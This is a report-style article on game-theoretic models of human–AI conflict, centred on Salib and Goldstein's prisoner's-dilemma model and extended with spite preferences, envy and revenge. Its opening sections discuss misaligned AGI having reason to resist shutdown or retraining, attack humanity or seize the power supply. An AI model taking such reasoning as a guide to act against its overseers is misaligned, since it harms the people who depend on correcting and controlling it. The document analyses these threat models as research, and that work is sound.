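# Spite in game-theoretic models of conflict between humans and AI

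## Modelling conflict between humans and AI as a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and political scientists use it to analyse price wars, arms races and the outbreak of wars, and a small literature now applies it to a possible conflict between humanity and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These models usually assume that each side cares only about its own success. A spiteful side would also give up part of what it has to leave its rival with less. Adding spite can change a model's predictions because they depend on what the players want.

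A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a numerical payoff for each player under every combination of choices. Players prefer higher payoffs. The model below uses material payoffs, which count what a side ends up with, such as resources, survival and goals achieved, but not its feelings about the other side.

### The players and their choices

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein present what they believe to be the first formal game-theoretic model of competition between humans and AI. They ask which legal rules would make a catastrophic conflict less likely. The model has two players, "humans" and "AIs". "AIs" here means only artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can replace human labour across much of the economy and carry out long plans in pursuit of a goal.

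The model covers only AI systems that are misaligned, strategic and moderately powerful. A misaligned system has goals that differ from the ones people want it to have, and a strategic one anticipates what humans will do and plans around it. People can reliably control a low-power system however badly its interests clash with theirs. The article's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI could switch off instantly. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity at little risk to itself, and might need nothing from humans. Moderate power covers the wide range of roughly human-level systems in between, which have some chance of escaping human control but could also lose everything by trying. Salib and Goldstein limit the model to this range because they think law can change the outcome only there, since humans can contain weaker systems without any new law and no law would restrain stronger ones.

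Salib and Goldstein write that the danger comes from ownership and scarce resources, and does not depend on AIs being evil or hating humans. Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company may retrain or delete it at will, and courts and police will enforce that right. If a system shares forty percent of its owner's goals, the owner gains by replacing it with one that shares eighty percent. The system cannot achieve its goals once someone switches it off or changes them, so it has a reason to resist. Each side also sees the other's use of computing power and other resources as waste.

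Each player can either attack the other or ignore it and pursue its own goals. A human attack can mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and an AI attack is any strategy that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The model treats every attack as all-out because a partial attack leaves the victim able to regroup. For example, an AI that killed a single chief executive would soon face a much broader coalition of humans.

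The article gives the following payoffs, with the humans' number first in each cell.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

The numbers reflect four assumptions. A successful attacker gains resources that the victim would have used. Attacking uses up resources on weapons and destroys some of the prize. Offence has the advantage over defence, so attacking is better than waiting to be attacked. A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

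### Why both sides attack

If the AIs ignore the humans, the humans get 3000 by ignoring the AIs and 5000 by attacking. If the AIs attack, the humans get 0 by ignoring them and 1000 by attacking. Attacking is the humans' best choice whatever the AIs do, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. The table is symmetrical, so attacking is also the dominant choice for the AIs.

A dominant choice concerns one player at a time. Game theorists describe the joint outcome with the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing only its own. Mutual attack is an equilibrium because a side that stopped attacking while the other continued would fall from 1000 to 0. Peace is not, because either side could raise its payoff from 3000 to 5000 by attacking. The two one-sided outcomes are not equilibria either, because the victim could raise its payoff from 0 to 1000 by fighting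 back. Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium, although it gives each side 1000 and peace would give each 3000.

A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, so the equilibrium is a mutually destructive war that leaves both with lower material payoffs than peace would. Salib and Goldstein stress that this result depends on the order of the payoffs, not the exact figures. Winning unopposed must beat peace, peace must beat mutual war, and mutual war must beat being a passive victim.

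In this table, each side has two motives to attack. Greed is worth 2000, the difference between the payoffs for conquering a peaceful neighbour and leaving it alone. Fear is worth 1000, the difference between the payoffs for fighting an attacker and submitting to it (own calculation). If either motive were removed, attacking would no longer be strictly better regardless of what the other side does.

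In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each side prefers peace if it expects peace, and prefers to attack if it expects to be attacked. The game has two equilibria, mutual peace and mutual attack, so two sides that want peace can still end up at war because they mistrust each other.

In Chicken, mutual attack is the worst result for both sides, so each would rather yield than fight if the other attacks. The game has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither side picks its move at random. In each, one side attacks and the other yields.

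Small changes to the payoff table would produce either game. If a one-sided attack yielded 2500 instead of 5000, greed would no longer be a reason to attack, and the result would be an assurance game. If mutual attack yielded −500 for each side instead of 1000, submitting to an attack would be better than resisting it, and the result would be chicken (own calculation).

### Why the conflict is not zero-sum

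People often talk about a struggle with AI as though it were a chess match. Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, so the total never changes. The same logic applies when the total is fixed at a number other than zero, as when two heirs divide a sum of 6000.

The payoffs in the table do not have a constant sum. Peace gives the two sides 6000 between them, a one-sided attack 5000 and mutual war 2000. Mutual war therefore destroys two thirds of what the two sides would have had at peace, rather than just moving resources from one to the other.

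A zero-sum model cannot represent a war that leaves both humans and AIs worse off than peace would. In such a model, the two payoffs add up to the same total, T, in every outcome, so the AIs' payoff is always T minus the humans' payoff. If war leaves humans with less than peace does, it must leave the AIs with more. The same reasoning applies to any two outcomes, so no outcome can be worse for both sides than another.

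The loss of information becomes visible if one forces the Salib–Goldstein table into zero-sum form. One way to do this is to replace each payoff by half of that side's lead over the other (own calculation):

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 0, 0 | 2500, −2500 |
| **Humans ignore** | −2500, 2500 | 0, 0 |

Mutual war and mutual peace now have the same payoffs. The model no longer includes the 4000 units that war destroys, so neither side has a reason to prefer peace to ruin. Neither has a reason to negotiate either, because two enemies need an avoidable loss to have something to bargain over. Studying whether a conflict will end in ruin for both sides therefore requires a model in which the total payoff can shrink.

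### Contract and property rights as a remedy

The total can also grow, and the legal proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* depends on this. Salib and Goldstein first reject two simpler ideas. One is to impose legal duties on AIs and punish those that break them. An AI that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to lose, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it.

The second idea is to give AIs a few basic protections, such as a right not to be switched off or reprogrammed needlessly. Humans could still make them work for human ends. In the article's version of this game, humans choose between exploiting AIs and ignoring them, while AIs choose between attacking and obeying. If humans exploit and the AI obeys, the AI gets 1500 and humans get 3500. This is enough to keep the peace, because the AI prefers 1500 to the 1000 it would get from war, and humans prefer 3500 to the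 3000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

Under this peace, humans would be less safe if they grew kinder. If they stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs could get 5000 by attacking and only 3000 by obeying. The peace is also fragile. If a one-sided attack yielded 3999 instead of 5000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but humans would have to give the AIs more than 1000 to keep them from rebelling and keep more than 3000 themselves for exploitation to remain worthwhile. Together these exceed the 3999 available. Salib and Goldstein add that AIs would doubt the promise of basic protections anyway. The protections are a pure transfer, so whatever improves the AIs' position makes humans worse off, and humans would be tempted to withdraw them later.

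They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as corporations can. A contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a successful breach would leave no court in which to sue. But a court could enforce an ordinary commercial contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and could go on to enforce later ones.

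A single sale is a prisoner's dilemma when nobody can enforce it. If buyer and seller both keep the bargain, each gets 3. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0, and a seller who keeps both money and goods does the same to the buyer. Each expects the other to cheat, so no sale takes place and each stays at 1. Once a court can make the cheat pay damages, both keep the bargain, because breaking it would leave each with 2 instead of 3.

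A payoff of 3 looks feeble beside the 5000 on offer for conquest. But the parties can trade again and again, whereas an attack ends the relationship for good. After 1667 rounds at 3 a round, each side has earned 5001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the combined game, in which each side may attack or go on trading, comes to look like this:

| | AIs attack | AIs trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
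| **Humans trade** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

Attack is no longer dominant. A side that expects the other to trade does better by trading too.

This argument depends on how the two sides value the future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discounting is very light. If a side values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5000 only when *d* is above 0.9994 (own calculation). A side that discounted by more than 0.06 percent a round would prefer to attack however long the trade could last. But the article envisages many billions of agreements, and if thousands of rounds fit into a day, even an impatient side discounts very little from one round to the next.

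The argument also depends on whether an attacker keeps what it has already earned from trade. In the model it does not, and a side that attacks receives only the attack payoff as its total. The article's appendix gives a three-round example in which a one-sided attack yields 10 and each round of honest trade yields 4, so three rounds of trade yield 12, more than the attack. If the attacker could keep its earlier earnings, attacking in the last round would bring its total to 8 + 10 = 18, and peace would unravel backwards from that round (own calculation). Open-ended trade avoids this problem because no round is known to be the last. Salib and Goldstein say that the cooperative result requires play without a fixed number of rounds.

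Even where the remedy works as intended, it turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Salib and Goldstein expect rational players to settle on trade when it pays far more than conquest, but they concede that mistrust becomes dangerous when the two payoffs are close. If long-run trade is worth 6000 to each side, a player should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to five in six (own calculation). For this reason, Salib and Goldstein favour granting the rights early, before AIs are strong enough to attack. Humans could still compel AIs to work for nothing at that stage, so paying them would be a costly and therefore believable sign of peaceful intent.

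The remedy also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein respond to the fear that AIs will soon outdo people at everything by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that it is worth handing over work that would take one away from something more valuable. In their example, a tax lawyer who bills 1000 dollars an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she hires an accountant for 300 dollars because doing it herself would cost her 500 dollars in fees. A powerful AI that is short of computer chips might hire humans to maintain its servers for the same reason. An AI that is short of energy would not, since humans need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

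Their evidence that trade restrains violence comes from human history. Indian cities with a long record of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. One review that they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence reasonably supports a tendency among people, but none of it concerns a partner that might one day have no use for the trade.

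### Objections to the model

A two-player model is a simplification, because humanity is not one decision-maker and there may be more than one AGI. Salib and Goldstein reply that classic models of war also treat whole nations as single players, and that law coordinates millions of people around shared expectations. They think treating AIs as one player may even be accurate, because copies of one system with identical goals could act as one, and the first AGI might crowd out investment in others. Their reply is weaker for humans because, as they observe, a company that shuts down a misaligned system keeps most of the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everybody. The company and the public then have different payoffs, and one set of numbers for "humans" cannot represent both.

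Critics can also object that real adversaries have more than two options. They can threaten, spy, make concessions or do limited damage. The article defends its two-option model by arguing that a limited attack invites devastating retaliation, though a footnote acknowledges that one might doubt the victim's ability to strike back so hard. If limited attacks are safe, a model that offers only total war or total neglect leaves out much of what the two sides would do.

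The original table also describes a single round, while humans and AIs will deal with each other many times before any decisive conflict. This simplification is reasonable because an attack that permanently disempowers one side leaves it no later round in which to retaliate, and the threat of retaliation is what usually sustains cooperation in repeated games. The paper introduces repetition only with the trading game.

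The most serious objection is that nobody has measured the payoffs. Even if the result depends only on their order and not their scale, the order is in doubt. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could model the same situation as an assurance game or as chicken, and that some of their later conclusions are sensitive to the payoffs they start from. They choose the prisoner's dilemma because theorists have found it widely applicable and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty makes it a good test of a remedy, since a remedy that works in the worst case should also work in milder ones, but it is not evidence that the worst case is the likely one.

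Commentators often describe the race between AI developers, or between the United States and China, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each must build because the other will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description by including in the payoffs the chance of losing control of the winning system. When the chance is small, building is the dominant strategy and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When it is larger, each side would rather hold off as long as the other does, and the race becomes an assurance game. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the game changes when the probability of losing control reaches 10 percent. The players in that essay are rival groups of humans, but in models of conflict between humans and AI, too, changing a single estimate can produce a different game even when the players have the same two choices.

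A 2025 proposal to widen the Salib–Goldstein game applies the same lesson to humans and AI. It notes that AGI will probably emerge in an economy that already relies on AI, so each side would harm its own interests by attacking the other. In a version with moderate dependence, AIs help run supply chains and electricity grids, while humans control power plants and data centres. Each side gets 3500 from peace and 500 from mutual war. Humans get 3000 if they attack peaceful AIs, and AIs get 4000 if they attack peaceful humans. Humans would now leave a peaceful AI alone, but the AI still does best by attacking. Humans can foresee this, so the result is again war.

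With deeper dependence, peace is worth 4000 to each side, while a one-sided attack brings humans 2000 and AIs 3000. Neither side then wants to attack a peaceful partner, so the game becomes an assurance game without any grant of legal rights. These figures, like the original ones, are illustrative, but they show that war is the only equilibrium unless both sides value peace more than conquest. The proposal then replaces "humanity" with particular companies and states and adds intermediate options between attacking and ignoring. It leaves games with three or four players to later work.

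In all of these versions, as in the original, each side wants only its own material payoff and is indifferent to what the other receives. The two sides in the first table go to war without ill will, out of greed for what the other controls and fear of what it might do. Attack is already dominant there, so spite would not change either side's choice. Spite could change the outcome of the trading game, where peace holds only while each side would rather prosper beside the other than give up some of its own prosperity to see the other ruined.

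## Adding spite to the payoffs

Spite can mean a wish to see someone else lose, an act that hurts both parties, or the damage left by a bitter quarrel. In a game, the wish affects what a player tries to maximise, the act is one of the player's choices, and the damage changes the material payoffs. A modeller who enters the wish as damage will get the effect of spite backwards.

### Spite as a preference

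A spiteful side maximises a felt payoff instead of its material payoff:

felt payoff = own material payoff − σ × the other side's material payoff

The spite weight, σ (sigma), is how many units of its own material payoff a side would give up to lower the other side's payoff by one unit. A side with σ = 0 is purely self-interested, and a side with σ = 1 cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. A negative σ represents goodwill.

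If both sides in the Salib–Goldstein table have a spite weight of 0.5, their felt payoffs are as follows (own calculation):

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 500, 500 | 5000, −2500 |
| **Humans ignore** | −2500, 5000 | 1500, 1500 |

With a spite weight of σ = 0.5, the material payoffs stay the same, but peace feels half as good because the rival also prospers, and submitting to an attack feels worse than having nothing. The greed motive for attacking rises from 2000 to 3500, and the fear motive rises from 1000 to 3000. For any σ, the greed motive is 2000 + 3000σ and the fear motive is 1000 + 4000σ.

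*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes the same two effects in words. A spiteful agent minds a conflict less when it destroys resources on both sides, and values victory more because the loser ends up with less. In the table, war reduces each side's material payoff by 2000 but its felt payoff by only 1000. The paper defines spite as an intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences, so an agent that punishes a rival to deter it next time is not spiteful in this sense.

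### Two scales for the same preference

The economists Klumpp and Mialon (2013), in *On Hatred*, write the preference with a weight λ (lambda) that runs from 0 to 1:

felt payoff = (1 − λ) × own material payoff − λ × the other side's material payoff

As λ rises, a player cares more about the other's loss and less about its own gain. Multiplying all of a player's felt payoffs by the same positive number does not change which outcomes it prefers, so one can divide the formula by (1 − λ). The result is the σ form, with

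σ = λ/(1 − λ) and λ = σ/(1 + σ).

A λ of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a σ of 0.25, a λ of one third to a σ of 0.5, and a λ of 0.5 to a σ of 1. As λ approaches 1, σ grows without limit, so no finite σ can represent a player that cares only about the other's loss. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (Rossi, Tcheukam and Tembine, 2017) starts from separate weights on a player's own profit and on each competitor's, and divides by the own-profit weight in the same way. It calls a player whose own-profit weight is zero malicious, and compares such a player to a jammer.

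In both forms, a spiteful side resents its rival's material payoff. It might instead resent the rival's felt payoff, which includes the rival's own spite. Klumpp and Mialon show that this version reduces to the ordinary one with a different weight. If each side puts a weight of one half on its own material payoff and minus one half on the other's felt payoff, the equivalent σ is 0.5, whereas the same weights on material payoffs would give 1 (own calculation). σ is lower because a spiteful rival suffers when its enemy does well, so each side has an extra reason to raise its own material payoff.

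### Spite and zero-sum games

In Klumpp and Mialon's form, the two felt payoffs add up to

(1 − λ₁ − λ₂) × (the sum of the two material payoffs).

When λ₁ + λ₂ = 1, the players' felt payoffs sum to zero in every outcome, whatever the material payoffs are. This happens, for example, when a wholly hateful player (λ = 1) faces a purely self-interested one (λ = 0). The hateful player wants only to minimise the other's payoff, so the self-interested player must pick the choice whose worst possible result is least bad. In the Salib–Goldstein table, humans facing a wholly hateful AI could get as little as 1000 by attacking and as little as 0 by ignoring it, so they would attack.

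In terms of σ, the condition is σ₁σ₂ = 1. Suppose humans have a spite weight of 0.5 and AIs a weight of 2. The felt payoffs are then 1500 for the humans and −3000 for the AIs under peace, and 500 and −1000 under mutual war. In every cell the AIs' felt payoff is −2 times the humans', so halving the AIs' numbers makes each cell sum to zero (own calculation). This rescaling is needed because the σ form divides each side's payoffs by a different number.

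The condition also holds when both sides have a σ of 1. With λ = 0.5 on both sides, Klumpp and Mialon's formula turns the Salib–Goldstein table into the previous section's zero-sum table, where each side's payoff was half of its lead over the other. Anyone who treats a conflict with these material payoffs as zero-sum is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that both sides are very spiteful.

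Players can be more hostile than they are in a zero-sum game. When σ₁σ₂ is above 1, some losses to both sides would please both. With a spite weight of 2 on each side, peace has a payoff of −3000 for each and mutual war −1000, so both would choose war even if they could sign a binding peace agreement (own calculation).

Adding spite to a game whose material payoffs are already zero-sum has no effect on behaviour. The other side's payoff is then a fixed total T minus one's own, so the felt payoff becomes

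own − σ × (T − own) = (1 + σ) × own − σT.

If two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, subtracting a multiple of the opponent's payoff from a player's own stretches the player's payoffs and shifts them by a constant, but leaves their order unchanged. An heir dividing 6000 with a brother he hates wants as large a share as possible, and so does an heir who is fond of money and indifferent to his brother. A chess player who loathes her opponent also has no reason to choose different moves. In a model of conflict between humans and AI that starts from zero-sum material payoffs, no amount of spite will therefore change either side's choices.

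### Spite as an act

Biologists classify behaviour by its results. *War and peace*, a review of social behaviour in infections, describes four categories that go back to W. D. Hamilton. Mutual benefit helps both parties, selfishness helps only the actor, altruism helps only the recipient, and spite harms both. Hamilton's 1970 theory of spite covers acts that harm the actor and usually harm the victim more. *Is Stupidity Strength?* (2019) gives the example of a gene that could spread, although it benefits nobody, because it harms the animals carrying it less than those that do not. The essay also notes that many apparent cases of spite are really selfish. A male bowerbird that wrecks other males' nests gets more chances to mate because his own looks better by comparison.

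Hamilton explained spite by genetic relatedness. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* shows that indiscriminate spite cannot evolve, because the harm has to fall on individuals that are genetically less similar to the actor than those who benefit. This explanation does not carry over to a conflict between humans and AI, but the way of counting the harm to each side does. If an act lowers the actor's payoff by *c* and the victim's by *h*, a side that cares only about the immediate result will carry it out when its spite weight σ exceeds *c*/*h*. A side with a spite weight below 1 will therefore commit only spiteful acts that hurt the victim more than itself (own calculation).

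By this standard, neither side in the original Salib–Goldstein game ever acts spitefully. Attacking a peaceful rival and fighting back against an attacker both raise a side's own material payoff, so both acts are selfish, even though together they lead to mutual destruction. Mutual destruction is therefore not evidence of a spiteful preference. Even a spiteful act doesn't prove that a side has such a preference, since a purely self-interested side may accept a loss now to frighten its rival into offering better terms later.

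### Spite as a shared loss

A modeller might reason that spiteful enemies fight more destructively, and represent spite by subtracting something from both payoffs when the two sides fight. Taking 1500 from each side in the mutual-attack cell gives this table (own calculation):

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | −500, −500 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

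This change turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, because submitting to an attack is now better than fighting back. The supposed spite has made each side less willing to fight. No payoff in this table reflects a wish to see the other side lose. Both sides still care only about themselves, and they now have more to lose from a war.

If the sides really want each other to lose, they again have a motive to fight back. In this table, fighting back lowers a side's own payoff by 500, but it lowers the attacker's from 5000 to −500, a loss of 5500. This is a spiteful act in the biologists' sense, and a side will choose it when its spite weight is above 500/5500, or one eleventh. Above that weight, attacking is again the dominant strategy for both sides, and for weights between one eleventh and 1 the game is again a prisoner's dilemma (own calculation). A fairly small amount of real spite therefore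 cancels the deterrent effect of a loss larger than the whole payoff from the original war.

Macé and colleagues point out that spite does not by definition raise the expected costs of conflict, but a modeller may have good reason to think that a particular spiteful enemy would do more damage. The extra damage then belongs in the material payoffs, and the spite weight applies to the result. At a σ of 0.5, a loss of 1500 on each side counts as a loss of 750 to each player, because each values half of its rival's loss as a gain. At a σ of 1, the same loss has no deterrent effect (own calculation).

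### Envy, revenge and suspicion

A constant σ describes unconditional spite. The side would give up some of its own payoff to harm its rival whether it was winning or losing, and whether or not the rival had done anything to it. In most economic models, ill will is conditional.

Envy depends on who is ahead. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) subtracts two terms from a player's own payoff: α times the amount by which the other player is ahead, and β times the amount by which the player is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than α, so players mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. A player who is behind acts as if it had a spite weight of α/(1 + α). With an α of 4, this weight is 0.8, and the player would give up one dollar to cost the other 1.25 dollars. Once ahead, the same player feels something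 like guilt, and with a β of 0.5 it is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other.

Envy changes the conflict game differently from unconditional spite. Peace in the Salib–Goldstein table gives both sides 3000, so an envious side still values it at 3000. Envy makes submission feel worse and so strengthens the fear motive, but it adds nothing to greed. Guilt reduces greed, and if its weight β is above 0.4, a side would rather have 3000 in peace than 5000 by conquest. If both sides have this preference, the game becomes an assurance game (own calculation). The model suits people who resent a richer rival but would leave an equal alone. It cannot represent a side that enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but exclude them because they have almost no influence on the outcome of the experiments they consider.

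Revenge depends on what the other side does. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, observes that people like to help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. In his model, a player's attitude depends on whether it receives more or less than a fair amount and on its beliefs about the other's intentions. *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* uses a simpler formula that separates revenge from unconditional spite. A player decides whether to destroy part of a partner's money at a cost *c*. It gets a fixed satisfaction *S* from destroying, plus *R* times the probability that the partner will destroy too, and it destroys when the total exceeds *c*. If it is certain that the partner won't destroy, a player with a high *R* and an *S* of zero won't either.

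In a conflict between humans and AI, revenge (spite directed only at attackers) strengthens the fear motive and leaves greed unchanged. It could make war harder to avoid once one side expects it, but it would not give either side a reason to break a peace that both trusted. Revenge is the better assumption when a side would stop being hostile if the other stopped being aggressive.

A side may also respond to the other's character, as far as it can guess it. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives every player a type *a* between −1 and 1, with negative numbers for spiteful players. The weight that a player puts on a rival's payoff is

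(own type + *r* × the rival's type)/(1 + *r*),

where *r* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the rival's type matters. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the humans are neutral, with a type of 0. Facing AIs of type −0.6, they would have a spite weight of 0.2. Facing AIs of type 0.6, they would have the same amount of goodwill (own calculation). Players cannot observe each other's types directly, so every move also conveys information about the player who makes it. An AI that made a harsh demand could turn neutral humans against it even if the demand did them little harm.

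Levine adopted this form because unconditional spite did not fit his data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Levine worked out from the rejections how spiteful the second players would have to be. If the first players came from the same population, they should have demanded much more than they did. His form is the natural choice when two sides know little about each other and learn from each other's behaviour, as is likely with people and a new kind of AI.

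### Relative gains between states

Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states seek absolute gains or gains relative to their rivals. A state that cares only about its lead has the same felt payoff as a side with a σ of 1. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argues that this concern impedes cooperation between two actors and helps to justify treating their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. He argues that it matters much less if the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. Such a concern would therefore have the most influence in a two-player model, such as one of humans and AIs. Joseph Grieco objects, in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, that Snidal's assumptions avoid the argument for relative gains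 instead of confronting it.

The political scientist Robert Powell thought that both camps had mistaken an effect for a cause, as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains. How much a state minds its rival's gains depends on its security, for instance on whether attack is easier than defence, so a theory should explain this concern rather than assume it. Likewise, if humans object to an AI's growing wealth only because it could use that wealth to attack them later, they are afraid of it, and a model should include the later attack. A fixed σ would wrongly imply that they would still want the AI to be poor once it could no longer hurt them.

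The next table compares these assumptions in the Salib–Goldstein game. It shows how much felt payoff a side gains by attacking a peaceful rival (greed) and by fighting back against an attacker (fear). A negative number means the side would rather hold back. The figures are this report's own calculations.

| Change to both sides' payoffs | Greed | Fear | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2000 | 1000 | Prisoner's dilemma |
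| Loss of 1500 each in mutual war | 2000 | −500 | Chicken |
| Unconditional spite, σ = 0.5 | 3500 | 3000 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Revenge on attackers only, σ = 0.5 | 2000 | 3000 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Envy without guilt, α = 1, β = 0 | 2000 | 6000 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Envy with guilt, α = 1, β = 0.5 | −500 | 6000 | Assurance game |
| Concern only for the lead, σ = 1 | 5000 | 5000 | Zero-sum |

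### Checking a spite term

A quick test of any model is to increase its spite term and see whether fighting back becomes less attractive to a side under attack. If it does, the term is a cost of war rather than a preference for the other side's loss. A reader can also check whether the material payoffs have a constant sum, in which case spite could not change anything, and whether a reported weight is a λ or a σ.

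A spiteful player compares its own payoff with another player's, so both must be in the same units, as Levine notes. In ordinary game theory, one can multiply all of one player's payoffs by ten without changing the analysis. But if the AIs' payoffs in the Salib–Goldstein table were ten times larger, humans with a σ of 0.5 would value peace at −12,000 instead of 1500 (own calculation). Sums of money in a laboratory are easy to compare, but there is no agreed way to compare human survival with an AI's success in reaching its goals. A spite weight between the two therefore means little unless the modeller specifies what one unit of payoff is worth to each side.

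Levine also warns that his formula, in which spite grows in proportion to the payoffs, would not suit large stakes. He fitted it to experiments over about ten dollars. A person who would give up one dollar to make a stranger lose four might not give up a quarter of everything they own to make the stranger lose everything, and a war between humans and AI would involve stakes that large.

Whether hostility should be modeled with a spite weight also depends on its source. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* points out that a tournament that rewards programs by rank gives each one a reason to harm the others, because it can move up the ranking when a rival fails. A program that harms a rival may be doing so only to win its own prize. In that case, the rank reward belongs in the program's material payoff, and adding a spite weight would count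 the same motive twice.

Finally, a model has to specify what each side knows about the other's spite. *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* studies an auction in which the loser also has to pay, and assumes that both bidders know each other's spite weights. Earlier work on the same auction paired a spiteful bidder with one who did not suspect the opponent's malice, and found that the conflict could escalate. A Nash equilibrium calculated from spite weights that both sides know may therefore be a poor guide to a first clash in which one side does not expect the other's spite.

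## Finding the outcome when each side can attack or hold back

When each side has only two choices, we can find the equilibria by asking whether each side would attack a rival that holds back and whether it would fight back against one that attacks. A side with enough spite would do both. How much spite this takes and whether it changes the outcome depend on the game.

Game theorists write the payoffs of a symmetric two-choice game with four letters. Each side gets R when both hold back and P when both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets T and the other gets S. *Cognitive hierarchy theory and two-person games* (2016) defines the games by the order of these payoffs. T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, R > T > P > S is a stag hunt or assurance game, and T > R > S > P is chicken.

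The three examples below start from Salib and Goldstein's figures. The prisoner's dilemma uses them unchanged. In the assurance game, a one-sided attack gives the attacker 1500 instead of 5000, as it might if conquest destroyed most of what the attacker hoped to seize. The chicken game uses the table from the previous section in which mutual attack leaves each side with −500. All thresholds, probabilities and outcomes in this section are this report's own calculations unless the text names a source.

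### The two spite thresholds

Each side gets the same material payoff as its rival at peace and in mutual war, so a side with spite weight σ has a felt payoff of (1 − σ)R at peace and (1 − σ)P in war. Its felt payoff is T − σS if it attacks a peaceful rival and S − σT if it submits to an attack.

A side attacks a peaceful rival if T − σS is greater than (1 − σ)R, which means

σ > (R − T)/(R − S).

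It fights back against an attacker if (1 − σ)P is greater than S − σT, which means

σ > (S − P)/(T − P).

The top of each fraction is what the attacker loses by attacking, and the bottom is what the other side loses. Both thresholds are therefore cases of the earlier rule that a side will harm its rival when σ exceeds *c*/*h*. A negative threshold means that a side does better by attacking even without spite.

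| Game | R | T | S | P | Attacks a peaceful rival if σ is above | Fights back if σ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3000 | 5000 | 0 | 1000 | −2/3 | −1/4 |
| Assurance game | 3000 | 1500 | 0 | 1000 | 1/2 | −2 |
| Chicken | 3000 | 5000 | 0 | −500 | −2/3 | 1/11 |

Attack is dominant for a side whose σ is above both thresholds. Both thresholds are below 1 in all three games because T is greater than S, so a side that cares only about its lead over the other (σ = 1) always attacks.

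### Prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side attacks whether or not it is spiteful, so the outcome is always mutual war, with a material payoff of 1000 for each side.

Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, reaches the same result for another set of payoffs. Karev uses the same formula for spite as the felt payoff, with β in place of σ, and classifies games by the signs of R − T and P − S. A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 keeps the same signs for every β from 0 to 1. The signs stay the same in any prisoner's dilemma, because spite strengthens both the greed and fear motives.

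Only goodwill could change the outcome of a single round. Peace would become an equilibrium only if each side valued a unit of the other's payoff at least two thirds as much as a unit of its own. With goodwill between one quarter and two thirds, the game would be chicken, because each side would still attack a peaceful rival but would rather submit to an attacker than fight. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) derives similar thresholds for altruism in all three games, but its formulas give different numbers because they use the logarithms of the payoffs.

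Spite matters more when the two sides meet repeatedly. Suppose the table describes one round of a long rivalry in which both sides survive each attack, as they might survive sabotage or the seizure of some equipment. Both sides hold back until one attacks, and then both attack in every later round. This is the harshest punishment possible in this game, because a side under attack can always get the mutual-war payoff by fighting back.

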